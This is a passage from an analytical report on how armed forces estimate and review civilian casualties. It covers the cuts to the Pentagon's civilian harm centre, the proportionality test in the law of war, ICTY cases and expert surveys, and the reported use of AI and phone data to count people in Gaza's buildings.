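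The plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence analysts and commanders use for levels of certainty. If "probably empty" means a 60% chance to an analyst and a 95% chance to a commander, a reviewer auditing the estimate can't tell from those words what the commander believed about the risk. The inspector general concluded that the Joint Staff's work might not standardise these terms, but the Joint Staff disputed this.

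### The reversal

In February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Center. The Army also proposed abolishing the action plan and DoDI 3000.17. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, many of the staff had left, and the Army had ended funding for the database, which had been on track to enter use on 1 October 2025.

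The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, seven civilians and two service members. Turse found these numbers in an unreleased Pentagon report, and two defence officials confirmed in July 2026 that the Center was still that small. They also said the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the attack on the school in Minab. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, told Turse that the Pentagon had kept a "thread" of the programme mostly so it could say it was following the law.

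Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to operate the Center. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the Center. The Center and the instruction still exist, though Just Security describes them as "significantly degraded". The duty to improve the estimation method therefore presumably still exists, but fewer people are available to collect the evidence needed to improve it.

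The inspector general wrote in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Senator Jack Reed accused Hegseth of having "gutted" the Center. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's evaluation a "whitewash".

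The inspector general recommended that the policy office make a plan to comply with the law. The department's policy chief did not agree that the plan was necessary, and replied that reviews of the Center and the policy were under way. The inspector general also recommended that the Joint Staff provide model guidance and training to "standardize and expedite" the commands' work. The Joint Staff partly agreed, but said it already shared lessons with the Center and asked the inspector general to remove the word "expedite". The inspector general classed both recommendations as unresolved.

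Joint Staff and command officials warned that the cuts could harm military operations, because attacks on the wrong targets waste weapons and damage alliances. Accurate records of civilian harm can therefore help the military as well as civilians, which makes it harder to defend the cuts as a way to focus on fighting.

### An AI assistant for assessments

The Center was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments while it was losing most of its staff, according to the report that Turse obtained. The Pentagon had not released the report, and outsiders cannot judge the assistant's accuracy without a published test.

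A current language model can translate local news, find several posts about the same explosion, and compare a reported time and place with a log of strikes. Much of this work is tedious, and Central Command has a large backlog. Software that found a likely match in minutes would leave investigators more time for difficult cases.

An assistant would be less useful if the main problem is missing evidence. Suppose the military has 300 open cases, and an assistant helps staff close all of them in a month, 280 for lack of evidence. The military might know little more than before about how many people it had killed. Staff might learn more by phoning one surviving neighbour than the assistant could from a thousand pages of files.

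The military's past decisions would also be a poor guide to whether the assistant was right. If investigators often rejected true reports, an assistant that agreed with them 95% of the time would repeat most of their mistakes. A better test would use reports that the military rejected but that later evidence from survivors or the site showed to be true. If the assistant rejected most of these too, it would speed up the process without correcting most of its errors.

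Losing the database makes such a test harder, because the assistant's developers would need well-organised records of old cases. The database was also meant to support three of the Center's nine legal purposes. An AI assistant can search and summarise records, but it does not replace them.

### Whether armed forces compare estimates with outcomes

No public document shows that any armed force routinely compares each casualty estimate with the actual casualties. The United States is the best place to look, because it is one of the few countries whose military publishes civilian casualty figures. But the 2018 study that Larry Lewis co-authored found that nobody had calibrated the American method with real-world data.

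Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon routinely updates the method. These updates could include secret comparisons of this kind, but the public evidence gives no reason to assume that they do.

Even the abandoned database might not have let a reviewer test the estimates. The inspector general describes it as a system for standard reports of civilian harm incidents. The reviewer would also need records of strikes that harmed nobody, and the same identification number on each strike's estimate and outcome.

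Strikes rated low before Level 5 usually have no casualty estimate to compare with the outcome. A reviewer could still check how often such strikes injure someone, but would have to decide whether one injury in a hundred strikes means the method has failed or is working as intended.

### Strikes that did not happen

Even if investigators found every casualty, the strikes that go ahead would still not be a fair sample of all those assessed, because commanders call off some strikes with high estimates.

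Suppose planners consider 200 strikes, each of which would cause four casualties. The method estimates two casualties for half of the strikes and six for the other half, so its average estimate of four is correct. But if commanders call off every strike with an estimate above five, only the hundred with an estimate of two go ahead. Those strikes cause 400 casualties instead of the predicted 200, so a reviewer would conclude that the method underestimates casualties by half.

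The reviewer's conclusion would be true of the approved strikes but not of the method as a whole. A commander who sees an estimate of two should expect four casualties, because commanders are more likely to approve strikes when the estimate is too low. If the reviewer doubled all the estimates, the low ones would become correct, but the high ones would rise from six to 12, three times the true figure. Nobody would notice this error, because commanders would still call those strikes off.

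Planners create a similar problem when they change a strike to reduce the estimate. If they replace a large bomb with a small one, investigators can learn only what the small one did. If planners instead changed an assumption, such as the number of residents at home, and kept only the final estimate, a reviewer would not know that an earlier one was higher. Keeping every version would take little effort and would let the reviewer see what had changed.

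Some outcomes for high estimates come from strikes that a senior official approved even though the estimated casualties exceeded the limit. These strikes are unusual because officials are more likely to accept high casualties for an important target, and planners may have studied those targets more carefully than most.

Investigators can also learn from a cancelled strike. They can check whether the apartment building was really a home and how many people lived there, though they cannot find out how many the bomb would have killed. If analysts assumed 30 residents and later observation or interviews show there were 12, the estimate was probably too high. Such checks would test the information about civilians, which was wrong or missing in several of the worst strikes, but not the weapon tables.

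## Whether "excessive" harm can be measured

A commander who knew for certain that bombing the warehouse would injure or kill four civilians would still have to judge whether four was too many. Analysts count casualties in people, but they have no unit for military advantage, which may consist of destroyed rockets, a delayed attack or a general who can no longer reach his troops by radio.

Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, but people can still compare some such values. Most would agree that losing a hand is worse than missing a train. The dispute about proportionality is over how many strikes are as clear as that, and how to judge the rest.

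*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss 2019) reports that some delegates negotiating Additional Protocol I objected that the proportionality rule compared incommensurate values. They feared that an attacker could override the protection of civilians by claiming a large enough advantage. The conference adopted the rule anyway, and the ICRC's commentary accepts that it leaves a fairly broad margin of judgment.

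Harm to civilians has no single unit either, because the rule covers deaths, injuries and damaged property. Ten deaths are worse than five, but Schmitt and Schauss ask how to compare damage to an electrical substation that a town depends on with damage to several empty warehouses.

Saving the lives of the attacker's own soldiers is one gain that does seem to share a unit with civilian deaths. If clearing a building on foot would kill three soldiers and bombing it would kill three residents, both losses can be counted in lives. But lawyers disagree about whether protecting one's own troops counts as military advantage. Bohrer and Osiel (2013) discuss the philosopher David Luban's idea of a risk-transfer ratio, which compares the risk a tactic removes from soldiers with the risk it adds for civilians. Even with a common unit, someone has to decide what ratio is acceptable.

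### A formula with a gap in it

Schmitt and Schauss write the proportionality test as a formula. An attack is unlawful if

Σ [value of each civilian or object × probability of harm]

is excessive relative to

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it

The symbol Σ means the attacker adds up the harm to everyone and everything at risk. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon will kill or destroy it, and how closely its loss is connected to the result the attacker wants.

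In a hypothetical strike on an insurgent commander, there is an 80% chance that he is in the building, a 70% chance that the bomb kills him if he is, and a 50% chance that his death disrupts his group's operations. The strike therefore has a 28% chance of disrupting them (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). An officer who weighs the expected civilian deaths against certain disruption overstates the advantage by a factor of more than three. A reviewer could find that mistake without having an opinion on how many deaths the disruption would justify.

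The formula uses the word "excessive" where an equation would have a mathematical sign, and it assigns no numbers to the values. Schmitt and Schauss say that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, and that they offer the formula only as a way to think about uncertainty. They also reject the idea that an attack becomes unlawful as soon as the harm slightly outweighs the advantage, and they agree with a group of experts convened at Harvard that the imbalance must be "significant". So even with a common unit for harm and advantage, lawyers would still have to agree on how far the harm may exceed the advantage.

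Experts also disagree about how to count harm that might not happen. Suppose a bomb has a 40% chance of destroying a house and killing all twenty people inside. Schmitt and Schauss would multiply twenty by 40% and count eight deaths. The Harvard experts count harm only if it is more likely than not, so they would count none. In the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, most of the experts thought that an attacker must count harm in full if it is expected and may ignore it if it is speculative. They would count either twenty deaths or none, depending on whether a 40% chance makes the harm "expected".

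| Chance that the house collapses | Deaths counted if multiplied by the probability | Deaths counted under a "more likely than not" test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 20 |

Multiplying the probability of a collapse by the deaths it would cause seems the better method, at least for a force that carries out many strikes. Ten strikes, each with a 40% chance of causing a collapse that kills twenty people, would kill about eighty people on average, and an attacker using the Harvard test would count none of them in advance. But an attacker who multiplies should also tell the commander that each strike will kill either no one or twenty people.

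### What counts as military advantage

The military value of a target can change greatly from one day to the next. As Schmitt and Schauss point out, cutting an enemy's communications achieves less if there is a backup system, and attacking troops who are retreating in disarray usually achieves less than attacking troops who are fighting. A fixed limit on civilian casualties for each type of target, such as five for a radio mast and ten for a bridge, would therefore often be wrong.

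Britain's military manual requires the military advantage to be "identifiable and quantifiable". The American manual lets a commander consider what a strike contributes to the attack as a whole, as do the declarations some states made on this point when they ratified Additional Protocol I.

On that wider view, the advantage can be harder to achieve. Suppose an army can trap its enemy only by destroying all ten bridges over a river. If each strike has a 90% chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). A commander who counts the trapped army as the advantage should use that 35% and also count the civilians near all ten bridges.

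The value of an advantage also depends on the government's goals. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026), an article on AI and decisions to go to war, argues that there is no universal scale of military success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. The same applies to single strikes. A bridge into a province matters more to an army that plans to retake the province than to one that plans to hold its present line. A reviewer who doesn't know the plan therefore can't judge the advantage of destroying the bridge.

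### Harm that comes later

A bomb that hits an electrical substation may hurt nobody nearby and still kill patients in a hospital across the city. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker has to count these deaths. Under the American manual, foreseeable harm counts only if it is immediate or direct. "Remote" harm does not count, because an attacker cannot accurately predict the many distant effects of an attack. Schmitt and Schauss would include any foreseeable indirect harm beyond mere inconvenience. They give the example of people freezing to death after a cyberattack shuts down a power grid in midwinter.

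The American argument is based on the difficulty of prediction, so it is weaker when someone can make the prediction. Suppose a hospital has ten patients on ventilators and enough generator fuel for 24 hours. Engineers think there is a 30% chance that repairing the substation will take longer than that, in which case half of the patients would die. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 (0.3 × 10 × 0.5). If the hospital had fuel for three days and the chance of repairs taking longer than that were 5%, the expected number would be 0.25. The American casualty formula counts only people inside the hazard area, so it would give zero for these patients in both cases.

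Software may make such predictions more common. The legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon points out that power companies already use AI to predict how a failure will spread to water supplies, transport and hospitals. Similar models could tell a commander how long a blackout would probably last and whom it would affect. Geairon argues in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) that this would change what an attacker can reasonably foresee without changing the law. A commander who had such a forecast could hardly claim later that the hospital deaths were unforeseeable.

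The models would still miss a lot, including the improvised repairs and the informal routes by which aid often travels, which Geairon mentions and most databases leave out. A forecast could therefore be too high if a quick repair saves the patients, or too low if a blocked back road leads to more deaths. Some harm is easy to foresee but hard to express in numbers, such as the loss of a school that also serves as a shelter. The experts at the ICRC's 2016 meeting discussed whether to count illness, mental harm and the loss of a dual-use object's civilian functions.

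### What the Yugoslavia tribunal decided

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) faced these problems in real cases. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, its chief prosecutor set up a committee to advise on whether to investigate NATO for war crimes. The committee's findings, in the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), are not a court judgment.

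The committee thought extreme cases were easy to judge. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For cases in between, the committee listed several questions but did not answer them: what relative values to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to include in the totals, over what time and area to measure, and how much danger a commander must accept for the attacking troops. It expected a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander to assign different values. It left the decision to a "reasonable military commander" and believed that such commanders would agree in many cases.

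The committee's assessment of one strike shows how little this settled. On 23 April 1999, NATO bombed the studios of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing between 10 and 17 people. The station was broadcasting again within hours. The committee doubted that stopping propaganda alone would justify the attack, but accepted that the station could be a lawful target if it was part of the military communications network. It then assessed the strike as part of a combined attack on that whole network, and concluded that the deaths were high but did not appear clearly disproportionate. It did not explain what taking the station off the air for a few hours contributed to the larger attack, or how many deaths would have been too many. An outsider can follow the committee's reasoning up to the point where it weighed the deaths against the military advantage, but can't reconstruct how it weighed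 them.

The committee advised against any investigation, because in every case either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence. Amnesty International objected that the committee had not explained what difficulties it expected in gathering evidence, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000).

Three years later, the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial judges assessed proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test establishes what information a court should consider, but it doesn't help the court decide what "excessive" means because the test itself uses the word.

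The judges nevertheless applied the rule confidently to the shelling of a football match in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja. They found the shelling indiscriminate, and added that even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers in the crowd, an attack on about 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been excessive. They reached that conclusion without needing a ratio of civilians to soldiers. According to the ICTY's summary of the case, the judges also held that a grossly disproportionate attack can be evidence that the attacker was aiming at civilians. Proportionality therefore helped to prove the crime of attacking civilians, and Galić was not on trial for misjudging military advantage.

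### The 200-metre margin in Gotovina

The tribunal's best-known use of a number came in the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, whose forces shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. The judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets or had treated whole towns as targets. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a military target, the judges assumed the gunners had aimed at it. They treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack on a civilian area. Relying heavily on this analysis, they convicted Gotovina in 2011 and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

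The appeals judges found in 2012 that no evidence supported a 200-metre margin and that the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it. The trial judges had also applied the same margin to guns firing from different distances, although artillery is generally less accurate at longer range. The appeals judges decided by three votes to two that the remaining evidence could not support the convictions, and they acquitted Gotovina. They did not set a different margin.

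The margin of error concerned whether the shelling was indiscriminate, not whether civilian harm was excessive. The trial judges separately found the shelling of Martić's apartment disproportionate, and they could not have used a margin of error to determine how much danger to civilians a small chance of hitting him would justify.

Even so, the case shows that a numerical audit of attacks can depend on the margin of error chosen. A shell that landed 300 metres from a barracks is evidence of a crime if the margin is 200 metres, but an ordinary miss if it is 400 metres. The choice would hardly matter if most of the stray shells had landed a kilometre from any target, but the whole case would depend on it if most had landed at 250 metres. An auditor who uses either margin should give the evidence for it and report whether the verdict would change under the other.

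The trial judges could have looked for evidence to support a margin of error for the guns, such as test firings and weather records, but such evidence cannot establish how many civilian deaths destroying a store of rockets would justify. A tribunal that rejected an unexplained margin of error would have even more reason to reject an unexplained ratio of lives to rockets.

### Asking experts for a number

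Researchers can test the NATO committee's belief that reasonable commanders would often agree. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) gave the same two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. They examined whether people's answers agreed, changed in response to the facts that ought to matter, and were distorted by irrelevant influences.

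The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded well to the relevant facts, while ordinary citizens did less well at both. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing on how many casualties were acceptable. Experts can therefore know that a more important target justifies more harm and still disagree widely about how much.

According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the level of agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. The researchers published these results three years before the Israeli military let its officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a low-ranking fighter. The officers surveyed may not have been those who later applied that limit, and people's answers in peacetime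 may not reliably predict what they would accept in a war.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of casualties, "but they couldn't". This is strong evidence against using expert opinion to set one exact number, but weaker evidence against the committee's belief, because people who disagree about a limit can agree about most strikes. Suppose five experts set the limit for a target at 3, 8, 15, 40 and 100 casualties. All five would accept a strike with two expected casualties and reject one with 150, but they would split over a strike with 20. How much the disagreement matters depends on how many real strikes fall between the lowest and highest limits.

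Other experiments help explain why people disagree. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgments responded to the relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies of ordinary people in Israel and the United States. Most participants read about a war of self-defence in which their side could attack a military headquarters in a populated area, then gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

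*Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people on the right consistently gave higher numbers of acceptable civilian deaths than people on the left, even when the countries were fictional and the participants were only observers. The researchers also asked how many deaths were unavoidable, to separate moral views from beliefs about what the attack would require. In the last study, they told participants that their own political group was either more or less tolerant of civilian deaths than they might have thought. This changed what participants believed about their group but not the number they gave.

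These studies suggest that much of the disagreement is about values, so giving everyone better intelligence would not remove it. However, they are not replications of the work with officers and academics, and trained experts may be less influenced by politics than the public. Averaging a panel's answers would produce a single number, but it would depend on who was on the panel.

Some differences are harder to defend as differences in values. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don’t know can hurt you*, asked people whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if a bystander would also die. More than twice as many approved when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew it was an innocent civilian. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so commanders are legally required to resist this shift in opinion, even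 though it can make sense to worry less about someone who may be an enemy fighter.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to *Unreliable Protection*, concluded that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggested turning to virtue ethics, which judges the character of the person who decides, such as whether a commander is honest and takes real care over civilian lives. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, instead wants the rule to focus on how forces reach a decision and how they investigate the harm afterwards.

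Both ideas give a reviewer something to check, such as whether the commander asked who lived in the building. But neither can fully replace weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because a conscientious commander could follow every procedure and still accept a hundred deaths to kill one lookout.

### Two warehouses

Suppose two strikes on warehouses are each estimated to cause four civilian casualties. The first warehouse holds rockets that a crew will fire at a crowded town tonight. The second holds the same number of rockets, but they have no fuel or launchers and nobody could fire them for months. Almost everyone would say the first strike is easier to justify. People disagree about how much an auditor can conclude beyond that.

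One view is that commanders already weigh civilian casualties against military advantage at some implicit rate, whether or not they admit it. A commander who approves four civilian casualties to destroy a store of rockets, but refuses ten for a similar store, has set a limit somewhere between four and ten. With hundreds of decisions, a reviewer could narrow that range and check whether other commanders used a similar one. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) rejects any general quota but notes that some military manuals give maximum ratios.

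Advocates of exchange rates could give a range to reflect the disagreement among experts, and even a wide range can be useful if it separates clear cases from doubtful ones. Suppose they set the limit at 10 to 40 casualties for the strike on the first warehouse and one to six for the strike on the second. Four casualties would then be acceptable for the first at either end of the range. For the second, the answer would depend on which end the commander chose, so someone else should examine that strike closely.

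The main problem with inferring a rate from past decisions is that the commanders may have been wrong. If officers regularly accepted 20 deaths for a low-ranking fighter, a program that learned from their decisions would treat 20 as normal. Commanders also refuse strikes for reasons unrelated to the target's value, such as the risk of offending an ally, so the inferred rate may not reflect their views on proportionality. Past decisions are therefore poor evidence of the right limit, though they are useful for detecting inconsistency. Programs that assign numbers to military advantage face the same problem.

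Another view is that nobody can put harm and advantage on one scale, but people can still rank clear cases. Philosophers support the first claim with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a careful judge can't say whether ten casualties would be excessive for the first warehouse. If the harm and the advantage were exactly balanced on a precise scale, nine casualties would clearly not be excessive. In practice the judge would probably be just as unsure about nine. The doubt covers a range of cases, so it can't come from an exact balance. A sceptic could reply that the scale is precise and the judge can't read it well, but an auditor would have the same difficulty either way.

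Ranking the two warehouse strikes shows that if the second is lawful, the first should be too, provided that everything except the advantage is equal. A commander who approves the second but rejects the first would need to explain why. But a reviewer using only the ranking would not catch a commander who approved both when only the first was justified. To catch that error, the reviewer needs to compare the strikes with cases that have an accepted answer, such as the sniper on the porch or the football match in Dobrinja. Few such cases exist, because forces seldom publish their reasoning and courts seldom judge a single strike on proportionality alone. Reviewers also can't rank two strikes this way if one has both a greater advantage and more expected casualties.

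Jessica Dorsey objects to the use of numbers more broadly. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), she argues that the law requires a judgment that depends on context, and that heavy reliance on computation can push this judgment aside. She uses the term quantification fallacy for the assumption that measurable inputs and outputs can capture the moral and legal complexity of war. Her example is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which American forces used in Vietnam to score how well they controlled the countryside. The scores depended on subjective reports and manipulated data, and gave a false picture of conditions in the villages.

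Dorsey thinks numbers distort decisions. A commander who sees a casualty limit may shift their own judgment towards that figure. Software makes this worse by producing recommendations so quickly that people have little time to question them, and officers who rely on it may lose the skill to judge for themselves. Above all, she argues that a focus on proportionality comes too early. The attacker must first take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, and only then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive.

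The two warehouses illustrate this last point. With a limit of five casualties, both strikes would look equally acceptable. But the second strike is not urgent, so the attacker could wait until the neighbours are out, watch the building for longer or use a smaller bomb. A commander who asked only whether four was an acceptable number might never look for a way to make it zero. Garlasco's recollection of how planners in Iraq treated estimates just under the limit is some evidence of anchoring in practice.

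However, judging without numbers also has problems. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist cites a warning from the psychologist Paul Slovic and Amichai Cohen that commanders who rely on gut instinct are open to strong psychological biases. One that Slovic has studied for years is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. A person who feels much the same about 20 deaths as about 40 needs the figures to notice that a strike killing 40 is twice as bad, and the general who approved the Mosul strike had no such figures.

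Dorsey's objection is therefore much stronger against casualty limits and computed verdicts than against casualty estimates. She wants forces to keep measuring harm but to include more kinds of it, such as displacement and lost livelihoods, and to compare what they expected before a strike with what they find afterwards. She proposes training officers by having them work through past cases in this way, so that they learn to judge by comparison with real strikes and their results.

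## Using AI to estimate civilian harm

Analysts often have to infer who uses a building and how many people are inside. Software can help by searching images and phone signals for evidence that a person would miss or have no time to look for. Counting people indoors is the hardest part. The best-documented attempt to do this with software, in Gaza, seems to have failed badly.

### What software can see

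Larry Lewis helped to show that nobody had calibrated the American estimates, and later looked for ways to improve them at CNA, a research organisation that works for the American military. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on studies of several thousand incidents of civilian harm and proposes four uses of AI as starting points. A program could recognise protective symbols such as the red cross, warn operators when people come near a target, compare the images used for a casualty estimate with newer ones, and detect when a drone has started following the wrong vehicle.

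Australian forces had already tested symbol recognition in the field by then. A red cross on a roof doesn't prove that a building is protected, because the enemy may be misusing the symbol or fighting from a real hospital, so the program would only alert a person, who could then check. Most homes carry no symbol, so software has to recognise them from their shape and surroundings. If it can tell a home from a warehouse, it can stop an analyst from looking up the wrong population density.

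Operators often concentrate on the target and miss people who walk into view, a failing that warnings about people near the target are meant to address. Lewis and Ilachinski used the 2021 Kabul drone strike, in which the team missed a child on the video, as a test case and concluded that several of their proposed tools might have helped prevent the deaths.

Such a program would raise many false alarms. Suppose it monitors 1,000 targets, and civilians enter the danger area at 50 of them. If it detects 90% of these arrivals and gives a false alarm at 10% of the other targets, it produces 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Operators may start to ignore the warnings if they learn that about two in three are false. But a force that wants to protect civilians should tolerate many false alarms, because a false alarm only requires a second look, while a missed arrival can lead to deaths.

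Computers can easily compare old and new images, which is tedious work for people. Extra vehicles outside a house, for example, may mean that more people are staying there. A comparison might also have flagged the new fence and sports field at the school in Minab. However, people may have moved in even if the images show no change.

The detection software that armed forces have deployed most widely is used mainly to find targets. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain. If accuracy here means the share of people and vehicles that the software finds, it would miss more than 70% of them, and an analyst could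 not treat a lack of detections as evidence that a street is empty.

Detecting something is also different from identifying it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the American military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected the vehicle, and the same detection could have prompted someone to check who was inside.

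### Phone data in Gaza

A camera overhead cannot count a family asleep indoors, but their phones may still be sending signals. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains how the Israeli military reportedly used those signals to estimate how many people were in a building. It divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. Software estimates the number of active phones in each sector from the signals that reach cell towers, then compares phone and Wi-Fi use with levels from before the war. This gives an estimate of the share of residents who have stayed. Officers then assume that people left each building at the same rate as they left the sector:

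people in the building = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents who remain

If ten people lived in a house and the software estimates that 20% of the sector's residents remain, the estimate for the house is two.

Officers typically did not watch a house to count the people there before bombing it, according to Just Security. The NZ Herald reports that the software also used image recognition on drone footage to count civilians in an area. Both accounts could be true, because footage of a street shows little about who is indoors.

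Human Rights Watch (2024) found part of what seems to be the underlying data on a public Israeli military website, apparently posted by mistake. The population figures for the 620 sectors matched a ten-year-old census, taken before more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born.

The estimate of how many people have stayed can be wrong too. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so a phone that stopped reaching the local cell tower might have had a flat battery rather than an owner who had fled. Errors in the two figures multiply. If 14 people lived in the house instead of ten, and half stayed instead of 20%, seven people are inside, but the estimate is two.

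Many children and elderly people don't carry phones. Comparing phone use with prewar levels would correct for this if whole families left together, because the number of people per phone would stay about the same. But if the people who stay are disproportionately old, ill or disabled, as seems likely when leaving means a long walk, the software will undercount them.

#### Why an area average fails for one building

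Even a perfect estimate for a sector can be badly wrong for individual houses. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with ten residents each, and 800 of the 1,000 people leave. The formula correctly predicts an average of two people per house. But people in a war often gather in places that seem safer. If the remaining 200 crowd into five houses, the estimate of two is wrong for every house in the sector, because those five hold 40 people each and the other 95 are empty.

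These errors would cancel out over many strikes if the military chose houses at random, but it doesn't. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israeli forces have a tool that alerts operators when a marked target's phone enters a particular place, which press reports say is often the family home. A house that a man has just returned to is probably occupied. In the example, the estimate for each of the hundred houses is two people, so an officer with a limit of 20 could approve a strike on any of them. But each strike on an occupied house would endanger 40 people, twice the limit.

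Something like this seems to have happened in 2025. In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them*, two intelligence sources describe strikes that killed families in homes the army had recorded as empty or nearly empty. The homes were in areas marked "green", where the software estimated that 20% or less of the population remained. At one school, the number of civilians killed was three times the number of people the army had thought were there. The formula multiplies the number of prewar residents, and a school has none, so an estimate for a school full of displaced families has to come from another source.

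The intelligence sources are anonymous, but their account fits what others have found. According to ThePrint, the New York Times reported that the military often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on phone use. The military says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. It could argue that a rough estimate was better than none in the first days of the war. Just Security accepts that this may be true of some strikes but rejects it as a general excuse, because Israeli drones watch Gaza around the clock and can observe a building within minutes.

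Just Security compares the method with a success from the Second World War, when Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Spies had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. The statisticians only wanted a total, but someone planning a strike needs to know about one building, and the phone model could be wrong about nearly every house in northern Gaza even if its estimate of the area's population were almost exactly right.

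Senior Israeli officials reportedly received repeated warnings about the model from their own side and from American officers. Officers could have tested it without much difficulty by watching fifty houses in "green" areas for a day, counting the people going in and out, and comparing the counts with the estimates. Just Security also recommends correcting the model with casualty counts taken after strikes, but the military seldom made them.

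Making the model's estimates more accurate would probably require more detailed surveillance of civilians, and Human Rights Watch argues that Israel's surveillance of Gaza already violates the right to privacy. Phone data that can show a family is at home can also help an attacker find the father.

### A range instead of a single number

A better model could report how likely each outcome is. In the hypothetical night strike near a house and an apartment block, the American formula gave 9.3 casualties. Suppose planners also have phone data, recent images and reports of displaced families in the district. They conclude there is a 50% chance that both buildings are empty, a 30% chance that they hold the usual number of people, and a 20% chance that displaced families have quadrupled that number.

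| State of the buildings | Chance | Casualties | Chance × casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Usual number of people | 30% | 9.3 | 2.79 |
| Four times the usual number | 20% | 37.2 | 7.44 |
| Average | | | 10.23 |

The average of about 10.2 casualties is almost the same as the formula's 9.3, so a commander who saw only the average would learn little from the extra work. The most likely result is that nobody is hurt, but there is a 20% chance of about 37 casualties. With a limit of 15, the local commander could approve the strike based on the average, even though 37 casualties would be more than twice the limit.

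The commander can also use the range, but not a single estimate of 10, to judge what is worth finding out. The crowded case accounts for 7.44 of the 10.23 expected casualties. If an hour of observation could reliably reveal whether displaced families had moved in, and the commander cancelled the strike only if they had, the expected casualties would fall by 73%, to 2.8, and the strike would still go ahead four times out of five.

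This example assumes that the house and the apartment block are always in the same state. If a program treated them as independent, the average would stay at 10.2, but the chance of both being crowded would fall from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Neighbours often flee the same fighting, and displaced families often arrive in a district together, so assuming independence would greatly understate the chance that both buildings are crowded. A reviewer would need to know which assumption the program made.

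A range can mislead people in other ways. If a summary gave only the most likely result, it would correctly describe this strike as having no expected deaths, in the everyday sense of "expected", and a hurried commander might read no further. The percentages could also be little more than guesses. To test them, investigators would check whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, which statisticians call calibration. If the software gave a 20% chance of crowding for each of 100 strikes and investigators found that 45 of the buildings were crowded, commanders would have been taking more than twice the risk they thought.

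### Whether AI has reduced civilian harm

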